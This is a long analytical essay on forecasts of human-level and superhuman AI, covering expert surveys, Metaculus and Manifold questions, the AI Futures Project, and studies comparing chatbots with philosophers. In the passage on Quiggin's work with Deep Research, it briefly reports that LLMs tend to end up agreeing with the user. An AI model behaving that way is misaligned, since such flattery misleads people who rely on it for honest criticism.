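Individual researchers disagree a great deal, as AI Impacts noted when it presented the 2023 results. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Both groups published at the same conferences and could read the same papers, so the difference suggests that something other than knowledge of AI shapes the answers.

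The answers behind the 2042 date were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate DeepSeek-R1 and most models trained to reason at length. The sample also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew it from. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, a more complete sample would have given an earlier year.

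### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked a smaller set of respondents a different question: when would machines be able to do every human occupation better and more cheaply than people? The forecast dates are decades later.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
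| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This makes little sense if we take the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could take over every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, and perhaps earlier, since many tasks aren't part of any occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls the two questions logically similar.

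Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but large groups from the same population gave answers that can't both be right. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large and thinks the definitions and framing explain some of it. Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something short with a clear result, like a benchmark item, while "occupation" made them think of a surgeon or a head teacher, with years of accumulated context and responsibility for other people.

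*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey of 296 machine-learning researchers, conducted in 2019. Its definition required AI to perform only "almost all economically relevant tasks" rather than every task, so it should have produced earlier dates. However, the results did not differ significantly from those of the 2016 survey. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys were three years apart, but researchers seem to have barely responded to this easier definition, despite responding strongly to a change of wording that shouldn't matter.

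Press reports mostly quote the date for tasks. *2022 AI expert survey results*, AI Impacts' summary of that year's round, notes that its combined date leaves out the answers about occupations. A reader who sees only "2042" therefore sees the answer to the question about tasks, which produces earlier dates. I would not average the two dates, since it is unclear what the average of two inconsistent answers would measure.

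### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of a standing panel. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and other specialists, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a Forecasting Research Institute survey about AGI, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Under the survey's unusually specific definition, AGI is a commercially available system that exceeds the 2025 performance of a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times as much as human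 labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that such a system exists. The Institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Because these years assume that AGI arrives this century, we multiply each probability by 0.8 to get the overall one:

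| By the end of | If AGI comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in the year *T* for which

$$0.8 \times F(T) = 0.5, \quad\text{so}\quad F(T) = 0.625$$

where *F(T)* is the conditional probability of AGI by year *T*. Since 62.5% is halfway between 50% and 75%, a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the overall median at about 2057 or 2058.

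That figure is only rough, because the expert with the median probability needn't be the one with the median date. An exact figure would require each panelist's pair of numbers. For example, one panelist might put the chance of AGI this century at 90%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes this century, at 30%. A second might say 80% and 90%, and a third 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the panelists' own overall chances for 2050 are 27%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 27%.

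The AGI question is about the probability of a majority vote by the panel, and that vote could also come years after AGI arrives, or before it does. The Institute had previously misreported the answers to a similar question. It asked experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had matched a "rapid" scenario, and in its report it presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that progress will be slow could still answer 23% if they expect 23% of panelists to misjudge it. The Institute corrected the wording after critics objected, as a discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records.

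### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, has much earlier dates, for easier targets. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a fairly lenient Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, outscore three quarters of students on the mathematics section of a US university entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice. In late July 2026, the combined forecast from about 1,800 people was August 2028.

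The "first general AI system" must meet stricter criteria than that. It must pass a longer Turing test with judges who try to expose it, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs, and direct a robot that assembles a model car from a kit. About 1,900 forecasters collectively expect this in October 2032. Assembling the car has little to do with outstanding thinking, so this requirement could delay the date even if the system were already writing excellent philosophy.

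A separate question is whether machines will reach parity with humans by 2040. To qualify, a machine must outscore at least two of three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, on a two-hour exam set by expert interviewers. Graduate students at strong universities are a higher standard than the typical adult, but they are at the start of their careers, and two hours is too short to develop a new theory.

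### The AI Futures Project

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that models how AI might speed up its own development. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The group later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its members' medians were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median to 2028 while the group was still writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

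The most likely year and the median can differ when a forecast has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and the remaining 45% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029 because the probabilities add up to 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029.

This caused confusion when the group published a new model at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the forecast for superintelligence had slipped to 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo's new estimate of "around 2030". According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the group replied that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing its old most likely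 year with its new median. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to about 2030.

The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly in the summer of 2026 and sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

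Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the old pace. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. A present acceleration changes their dates so much because AI that speeds up research can help produce better AI, which can then speed up research further.

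However, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Assuming the same 80% share, which is itself a guess, AI's contribution could range from about 1.2 to 2.6. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, but they doubt that any would overturn their main conclusions.

Other observers accept the direction of the change but dispute its size. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Assuming no effort to slow down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

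Naam also criticizes the measure behind many forecasts that general AI will arrive soon, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. He compares estimates based on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own internal work. After he adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools, the AI systems completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The METR-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR had allowed for up to a tenfold gap because an expert who knows the code works faster than the people it timed, but that explains only part of the difference.

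The effect on the forecasts depends on whether the gap is growing. If time horizons on real tasks lag by a constant factor of 33, they are about five doublings behind. With a doubling every four months, they would reach today's benchmark estimates in 20 months, and the forecast dates would slip by less than two years. Naam argues that horizons on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A lower growth rate would delay the dates far more than a constant gap would, but five months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

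He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. If most of the acceleration came from higher spending, the feedback that the November forecast depends on would be weaker.

### Whether any forecast asks about the best humans

Most of these forecasts set the bar below the best human thinkers, but a few mention them explicitly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, describes another survey that does, a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll asked separately about AGI, at the level of a well-trained person, and about superintelligence, which would considerably exceed the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields.

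| Forecast | Human yardstick | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, all tasks | "Human workers", with no level given | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 90th-percentile professional | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Ordinary people and students | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | A mixture of ordinary and skilled people | October 2032 |
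| Metaculus, parity by 2040 | Graduate students in three sciences | A yes-or-no question |
| Lifland and colleagues, Superhuman AI Researcher | The best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top experts in white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Cybernews, superintelligence, in Playtech | The best human experts | 5.9% say it exists; 20.6% expect it in six to ten years |

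AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence is ambiguous. "Every task" presumably includes proving major theorems and writing important philosophy, and a machine that did those better than human workers would have to beat the leaders of each field. Respondents may well have pictured an average worker instead. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent saw a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. Many researchers evidently thought that machines could still be far from that level when they first met AI Impacts' definition.

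AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it could exist without surpassing any great thinker, because a system can fail on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and still qualify. It could do a philosophy professor's teaching, marking and refereeing and write competent articles, but be unable to produce original ideas. A footnote to the Institute's post describes the target as exceeding "top human performance" on most non-physical work, but the definition in the main text sets a much lower bar, the 90th percentile.

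The Superhuman AI Researcher is compared with the best humans, but only in AI research, and the test is which workforce a company would choose. A company might prefer a hundred thousand fast, tireless and merely good AI researchers to a small team of brilliant people, even before any single AI had better ideas than the best person on the team. AI research also has an advantage over philosophy because a researcher can run an experiment and see whether the new model scores higher.

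Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes closer to the prediction about great thinkers, if philosophy counts as white-collar work and "top expert" includes its leading figures. The Cybernews question comes closest in its wording. But its 5.9% represents six people out of about a hundred, and the poll doesn't show whether they had philosophy in mind. In the same poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, so even a small group of researchers treats the two thresholds very differently. Some prediction market questions are directly about philosophy, but they have their own wording problems.

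### How well such forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of forecasts for 2042 or 2050, so readers can judge the forecasters only by older predictions, how their forecast dates have changed, and short-term questions whose outcomes are now known.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 past predictions of human-level AI. Over a third placed it roughly 15 to 25 years ahead, and they reported that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts'. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this apparent similarity to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their work is therefore not good evidence that expertise is useless here. The popularity of dates about 20 years away is still a reason for caution about AI Impacts' latest survey, in which the forecast date was 18 years away when the researchers answered. But the resemblance alone can't show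 that the date is wrong, because a correct date could also have been 18 years away.

Forecasts that keep moving in one direction may be biased. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose an earlier one now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. AI Impacts' date has moved earlier in every round, by a year or two between 2016 and 2022 and then by 18 years over the next two surveys. Four surveys of partly different people are too few to establish a bias, but they don't suggest that researchers have been too optimistic.

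Metaculus has erred in the other direction on its question about weakly general AI, where the forecast date has moved later even though AI systems have improved enormously. The question's requirements probably explain some of this shift. Developers have little reason to check whether a single system can both pass an old-fashioned Turing test and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* under the stated limits, so the forecast partly depends on when someone will run these tests.

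In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a forecast of the following five years that had notable successes and some misses, according to Astral Codex Ten. His group moved its forecasts later at the end of 2025, then moved them much earlier in November 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the recent one. Events with a 4% chance do happen, but we would also expect a surprise that large if the model was wrong. Mowshowitz complains that many forecasters waited for METR's report before they believed what AI companies had been saying for months about their own pace.

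The Forecasting Research Institute's survey provides the clearest short-term test. When it opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software task that any AI could complete with 80% success, on METR's scale, took a person 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast a record of 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored three hours and six minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

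This fits the Institute's wider conclusion from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is some reason to think 2050 is too late as well, since people who expect too little progress over eight months may also expect too little over 25 years. But the panel defines AGI in terms of whole occupations, and Naam's figures suggest that AI systems have done much better on METR's tasks than in real work. The experts could therefore underestimate progress on the benchmark and still be right about when AI will meet the panel's definition.

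## Forecasts about philosophy: prediction markets and philosophers' expectations

Few public forecasts name philosophy, and few people have bet on them. Most are on Manifold, a website where people bet mainly play money, so the prices are rough estimates. The forecasts are still useful because the people who created them had to write down what would count as an AI doing good philosophy.

The odds depend heavily on how the question is worded. In July 2025, 74 traders on Manifold's *Will AI create philosophy before 2030?* put the chance at 86%. That question resolves yes if more than 30% of polled Manifold users, or a significant fraction of academia, regard something an AI produced as a novel philosophical theory, way of thinking or framework. A user poll could therefore settle it without any philosopher reading the work. Jacob Pfau, one of the traders, pointed out that an AI is much more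 likely to produce an idea as interesting as longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority) than one that attracts as large a following among philosophers. He guessed that the first clever-sounding AI philosophy would be poor and get all the publicity, and that better ideas would follow one to three years later with less attention.

### An idea worthy of an encyclopedia

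Pfau wrote a stricter question on Manifold, *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, which describes an experiment. Three judges, who need only have a philosophy degree or be studying philosophy, each read short summaries of four ideas. Three of the ideas come from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a reference work written by specialists, and must be new to the judge. The fourth comes from an AI, and Pfau picks it, in consultation with another judge, to give the AI the best chance. The judges rank the ideas by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with them. The AI passes if at least two of the three judges don't rank its idea last. The AI's idea doesn't count if it is already in the literature.

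Third place out of four is a low bar. If the AI's idea is exactly as good as the others, each of the four is equally likely to come last, so a judge passes the AI with probability *p* = 3/4. If the judges decide independently, the chance of a yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = \tfrac{27}{64} + \tfrac{27}{64} \approx 84\%$$

The first term is the chance that exactly two judges pass the AI, and the second is the chance that all three do. Weaker ideas can get through as well:

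| How often a judge ranks the AI's idea last | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 25% (equal quality) | 84% |
| 10% | 97% |

An AI whose ideas come last half the time is clearly below the encyclopedia's standard, yet it would succeed in half of the experiments, compared with 84% for an AI of equal quality. A yes would therefore be only about 1.7 times as likely from an AI that matched the encyclopedia as from this weaker one. The AI would also have an 84% chance of success if the judges couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones and ranked them at random.

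Pfau knew that the test was noisy. In a comment in late 2025, he used a formula from a GPT model to estimate that there was about a 60% chance of a yes even if an AI idea would lose three out of four one-on-one comparisons with encyclopedia ideas. The formula wrongly treats a judge's three comparisons as independent, when a weak AI idea will tend to lose all of them. For ideas of equal quality, it gives 96% when the correct figure is 84%, and with standard statistical models of rankings, Pfau's 60% falls to around 40%. He suspected that his figure was too high, but he thought the market's odds, then about 10%, were too low.

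The price on Manifold was 26% in November 2024, with 210 traders, and 17% the following April. It was 19% on 13 December 2025 and 16% a day later, with 219 traders. AI models improved a great deal during that year, so traders must have become more doubtful about either the models' ideas or Pfau's chances of running the experiment and finding an idea original enough. If we ignore those practical doubts, 16% means traders expected judges to rank the AI's idea last in three cases out of four. The market was due to close on 2 January 2026, but its outcome is unclear, so we can't use it to check the traders' judgement.

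Even a yes would have been weak evidence about how AI compares with the best philosophers. The judges could be undergraduates, and one commenter observed that people's standards rise as they learn more philosophy. The judges also had to be unfamiliar with the encyclopedia ideas, which would have excluded many of the most famous ones. Pfau gave Saul Kripke's thought experiment about Hesperus, an ancient name for Venus, as an example of a suitable idea, but many philosophy graduates would recognise it. Pfau could also choose the best of everything the AI wrote, so the judges would have been partly assessing his taste.

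### An article in a prestigious journal

Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write* comes closer to ordinary professional standards. An AI must get an original article of at least 3,000 words accepted by one of 26 journals, which range from *Philosophical Review* to *Ratio*. Humans can't suggest the topic or help with the research, argument or prose, though they may make changes requested by referees. Neither the referees nor the editor may know that an AI wrote the article. Timothy Scriven, who created the market, excludes papers that are largely empirical or mathematical, close readings of a single text, and anything that relies on a trick.

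The price was 49% in April 2025, when the market had 44 traders, and 45% that June, when it had 46. Those traders had exchanged only about 5,000 units of play money, five times what Manifold offers a new user. Forecasters on Metaculus expected something similar for science as a whole. *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022) asks about the 50 top-ranked scientific journals. In August 2025, the median forecast was September 2028, and the quartiles were December 2025 and June 2033, but only 23 people had made forecasts.

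Scriven sets no limit on the number of papers the AI can submit, provided that it has no more than one under review at each journal. Suppose each submission has a 3% chance of acceptance. If the AI sends a different paper to each of the 26 journals, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.97²⁶, or 55%. After 50 submissions it is 78%. These figures assume that the papers succeed or fail independently, and are too high if papers by one system share the same weaknesses. Still, an AI could meet the criteria while writing much worse philosophy than a typical lecturer, who submits only a few papers a year.

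If the market resolved no, that wouldn't show much either. One commenter pointed out that for it to resolve yes, an academic would have to risk their career by passing off an AI's work as their own and then confessing. AI could therefore be good enough years before the market could resolve yes.

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written mostly by Claude, Anthropic's LLM. The philosopher Simon Goldstein supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his role to that of "a heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. The article wouldn't count on Manifold, because the journal isn't on Scriven's list, its editor knew that Claude had written most of the text, and a human had the main idea. It supports Goldstein's claim that Claude can write publishable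 philosophy under close direction.

Later that month, the journal banned AI-authored work. According to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, the journal argues in its new policy that journals identify talented researchers as well as spreading knowledge, and that there are far fewer other ways to identify talent. In October, the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* adopted a restrictive policy based on the view that philosophy is a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" (BJPS, 2026). A co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* disagrees, asking in the Slovenian newspaper article *Strokovna revija* (Delo) why a journal should reject a paper if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the standard.

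The Manifold prices from 2025 are therefore out of date. The models have improved, which should raise the chance that an AI could write such an article, but bans now give academics more reason to hide that an AI wrote it.

### Solving philosophical competence

The most ambitious question on Metaculus is will_aldred's (2024) *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* In November 2025, 44 forecasters put the chance at 11%. That is their estimate for five years after AGI arrives, not a forecast of when it will arrive. The question is due to close at the start of 2036, but Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system is now October 2032, which would put the fifth anniversary in late 2037.

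A yes here would mean more than a yes on either Manifold market, since a system could write a publishable article without being reliably good at philosophy. But the 11% is hard to interpret. A forecaster might give a low probability because they doubt that AI will reason well about philosophy, but they might also expect AI to surpass every living philosopher and doubt only that anyone could establish that the problem was "solved". Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful, but also regards verifying answers as the biggest part of the challenge.

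### What philosophers expected in autumn 2026

Philosophers have mostly made their forecasts on blogs, without probabilities. Jonathan Weisberg, a philosopher at the University of Toronto who co-founded the journal *Ergo*, argued in October 2026 that AI can already do much of the profession's routine work. Weinberg (2026), in *The Future Currency of Achievement in Human Philosophy*, quotes his claim that AI needs only a few hours and a little human guidance to write papers as good as 95% of those that philosophers publish. Weisberg added that the guidance might soon be unnecessary, if it wasn't already. He wasn't sorry about this, because if the journals collapsed, philosophers could still read, write and share their work without waiting years for referees. Downes (2026), in *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag*, a commentary on Weisberg's post, broadly agrees, and suggests that if an AI solved the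 problem of consciousness, only people whose jobs depended on keeping the question open would lose out.

Weisberg used the 95% figure rhetorically and didn't claim to have measured it. Even taken literally, it leaves out one paper in twenty, presumably including the work that makes someone one of the best philosophers. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, replied that as far as he knows, AI isn't yet producing excellent philosophical articles or books. He suspects its strengths may show up in a different format, such as interactive maps of how claims support one another.

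*Ravens and robots* (John Q, 2026) gives an example of "a little human guidance", the economist John Quiggin's work with OpenAI's Deep Research on a paradox about evidence. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "every non-black thing is not a raven", so a white shoe, which fits the second statement, seems to support the first. Quiggin thought of a counterexample and learned from the program that I. J. Good had published a more complicated version in the 1960s. The program's replies defended the standard view, gave him useful references, led him to refine his position, and eventually agreed with it. The resulting paper looked like the usual product. The program was clearly a capable research assistant, but Quiggin chose the problem and supplied the thesis. He also remarks that LLMs usually end up agreeing with the user, which is a serious fault in a critic.

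Eric Schliesser, a political theorist and historian of philosophy, expects a more thorough change. Writing on Crooked Timber, he predicts that philosophers and LLMs will write more and more papers together, until LLMs edit, referee and summarise all of them and are "effectively the only ones actually reading them". He thinks AI companies are abruptly taking over mathematics, where agreed lists of important open problems gave them clear targets. Philosophers have no such list, so he expects their profession to hollow out gradually, and to place more value on judgement and an individual voice. He admits that parts of this are polemical. Without a list, philosophers may avoid a conspicuous defeat, but forecasts about them are also harder to settle.

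There is some evidence that the first part of Schliesser's prediction is coming true. Max Noichl ran an AI-text detector on nearly 12,000 published philosophy papers and estimates that about 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance (*How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?*, Daily Nous, 2026). He set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of material from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 12%. But the detector counts any text that appears to have been generated or edited by AI, including a human's argument that an AI translated or polished, so the estimate doesn't show how often AI supplied the ideas.

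In a reply to Weisberg and Schliesser, *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (News For Wombats, 2026), P. D. Magnus argues that both overlook the history of philosophy. Philosophers read what Descartes wrote to understand his position. Following the historian Jordan Sand, Magnus argues that LLMs deal badly with primary sources because their output reflects the whole body of text they learned from and their makers didn't design them to preserve exact wording. He thinks that if LLMs wrote philosophy for one another, it would no longer include history the way it does now, and wouldn't be philosophy.

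Magnus has identified a gap in the other forecasts. Scriven's market excludes close readings of a single text, so an AI could satisfy it without doing the kind of work Magnus has in mind. If such work makes up more than 5% of what journals publish, and AI can't do it, Weisberg's 95% is too high. But the technical part of the argument may become outdated. An LLM can search the text of the *Meditations*, and quoting accurately is the sort of skill developers can train because accuracy is easy to check. Deciding what Descartes meant is harder, for people too. Magnus allows that there may be a way around the problem, but calls this a guess about the future.

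Other sceptics think the obstacle is philosophy's subject matter. A contributor to Leiter Reports (2026) argues that beauty, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions, which software lacks, and that philosophy is more like literature than a science. This would matter if philosophers judged a work partly by whether its author had felt what it describes. If they judge the argument on the page, they would need to find something missing from the AI's text itself. Their standards may also change with experience. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that 16 philosophers drew sharper boundaries around "genuinely philosophical thinking" as they came to recognise AI's formal competence.

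### Journal acceptance as a yardstick

Many of these forecasts use journal publication as a test because it is public and experts make the decision. But acceptance only shows that a paper is publishable, which doesn't distinguish the best philosophers from others who publish. Low acceptance rates don't change this as much as they seem to, because a journal that accepts one paper in thirty may be selecting partly for the taste of a few gatekeepers. In *When Mind and Phil Review are publishing papers by Claude 7.3*, an earlier post, Schliesser argues that leading philosophy journals keep their acceptance rates extremely low to produce prestige, which helps universities choose whom to hire, and that this slows the growth of knowledge.

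Referees also make mistakes, and AI may make some kinds more common. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says in Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen although "the underlying argument isn't quite there". Good prose used to be some evidence of careful thought, because both took effort. Prindle Institute (2026) discusses a defective AI-assisted article that got through review at the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Udo Schuklenk, the editor of *Bioethics*, responded that his publisher's automatic reference check would have caught it before it reached a referee. Such a check helps with faulty references, but it can't assess the quality of an argument.

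How strongly an acceptance suggests that a paper is good also depends on what else people submit. If referees accept half of all good papers and 5% of mediocre ones, and 20% of submissions are good, 71% of the accepted papers will be good. If a flood of generated papers reduces the good ones to 2% of submissions, only 17% of the accepted papers will be good, even though the referees are just as careful. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that some philosophy journals have already had such floods. Eric Schwitzgebel makes a related point in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). He argues that readers have more reason to think a text's thesis is worth considering if a human expert chose to write it than if an LLM generated it.

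If referees rely on AI, acceptance also stops being a human judgement. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) describes a doctoral student who apparently received an AI-written report from a well-known philosophy journal. BJPS forbids referees to use AI in formulating a report, but the ban is hard to enforce. If AI referees approved an AI-written paper, the paper might be excellent, or the systems might just share preferences.

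Even a careful human referee can't know how other philosophers will use a paper. Analysts would learn more by checking whether, after publication, specialists adopted an AI's distinction, taught its argument, or gave up a position because of it. Gettier's paper on knowledge became a classic because of how philosophers responded to it, while journals published many papers in the same years that few people read now. An AI that wrote an equally important three-page paper today wouldn't satisfy Scriven's criteria, which require at least 3,000 words.

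## Experiments that compare chatbots with philosophers

Experiments can avoid some of the problems with journal acceptance by putting the same questions to chatbots and philosophers, hiding who wrote each answer, and asking other philosophers to grade the answers. Few researchers have run such experiments, and the result most favourable to AI comes from a small study with serious gaps.

### Three years of blind grading

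For *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Meng, Ye and colleagues followed 16 Chinese-speaking philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025. At the start, nine were students, including three undergraduates, and four were professors.

Every year, the participants began by filling in questionnaires about AI and giving an interview. Each then proposed at least two questions that they thought would best separate a human answer from a machine's, and the group reviewed the list. Eleven philosophy professors, who did no grading, each answered one question chosen at random. An OpenAI model answered all the questions, in a new session for each. The researchers removed the names and mixed the answers, and the participants graded them from 1 to 5 on six qualities they had chosen themselves.

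The questions varied a good deal. One asked how Kant's categorical imperative differs from the utilitarian principle of the greatest happiness. Another asked for a defence of objective beauty against a colleague who points out how much taste varies between cultures. These were the average grades:

| Year | Model | AI | Professors | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
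| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | +0.44 |

In 2025, the AI led the professors by 0.7 on coherence, 0.5 on argumentative rigour, 0.4 each on accuracy, clarity and philosophical depth, and 0.2 on originality. Because it led on every quality, it would come out ahead however the qualities were weighted.

The AI's average rose by 0.90 in the first year and by 0.60 in the second, which doesn't show the acceleration that Meng and colleagues think occurred. The professors' average also rose, by 0.46 over the whole period, although the same 11 people wrote the answers each time. They may have improved with practice, but the questions may also have become easier or the graders more generous. Relative to the professors, the AI gained 0.53 in the first year and 0.51 in the second.

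There are also reasons to doubt the lead in 2025. Meng and colleagues report no test of statistical significance and no measure of agreement between the graders, and they say their data analysis is ongoing. They report that two participants dropped out in 2024 and two more in 2025, which would leave 12, but their list for 2025 has 14. They also chart how long people took with and without AI help, but their description of the method doesn't mention this comparison.

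With only 11 human answers a year, a few weak ones could lower the professors' average noticeably. If the quality of their answers had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the 95% margin of error for their average would be about 0.4 points in either direction, almost as large as the AI's lead. Each professor also answered one question while the AI answered them all, so the two averages may cover a different mix of easy and hard questions.

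The professors had little reason to do their best work. Each participant in the study received 40 yuan a year, about six US dollars. Meng and colleagues don't report how long the professors spent on their answers, or any check on whether they used a chatbot. The study therefore compares chatbots with what professors will write for almost no money, which may be far worse than what they would publish.

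Even if the AI reliably outscored the average professor, it might not outscore the best one. If the standard deviation was 0.6, we would expect the best of the 11 human answers to score about 4.9, well above the AI's average of 4.35. Part of that advantage would be luck, since each professor wrote only one answer. But the best philosopher in the study may still have been better than the model, and nothing suggests that the 11 included any of the world's leading philosophers.

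One likely flaw is that some graders could recognise a chatbot's style after years of using chatbots. Most of them doubted that AI could really do philosophy, so recognising its answers would more likely have lowered its grades than raised them. The rise from 2.85 to 4.35 is hard to explain without a large improvement in the models' answers.

### Shifting standards or better-informed ones

The participants' opinion of AI did not rise with their grades. In 2023 most resisted it, and one called ChatGPT "a sophisticated parrot". By 2024 most accepted it as an assistant for tasks such as sorting through philosophers' definitions of the sublime. In 2025 they granted that it was good at formal logic and reproducing knowledge, but denied more firmly than before that it could think philosophically.

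In the version of the study published in 2026, which Weinberg quotes, the researchers call this a "failure of expectation calibration", meaning that the participants' beliefs about AI stayed the same while its performance improved. Weinberg says that, on a cynical reading, the philosophers defensively raised the standard AI had to meet. The researchers suggest that the experience drew the participants' attention to parts of philosophy they regarded as irreducibly human, such as lived experience and the willingness to question one's own concepts. Weinberg suspects there is some truth in both explanations.

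Which reading is right seems to depend on the complaint, and the cynical reading has some support when the complaint is about depth or originality. One participant said in 2025 that true profundity lies in questioning what seems self-evident, and that AI always stays within the framework it is given. But the grading scheme already allowed an answer to earn the top grade for depth by challenging the foundations of the question, or by engaging deeply with the philosophical tradition. The AI averaged 4.1 for depth and the professors 3.7. The AI may have earned its grades mainly through its knowledge of the tradition, but if it were very bad at questioning assumptions, we would expect some sign of that in the grades. Participants also said in interviews that AI lacks originality, then credited it with originality when they couldn't see who had written the answer.

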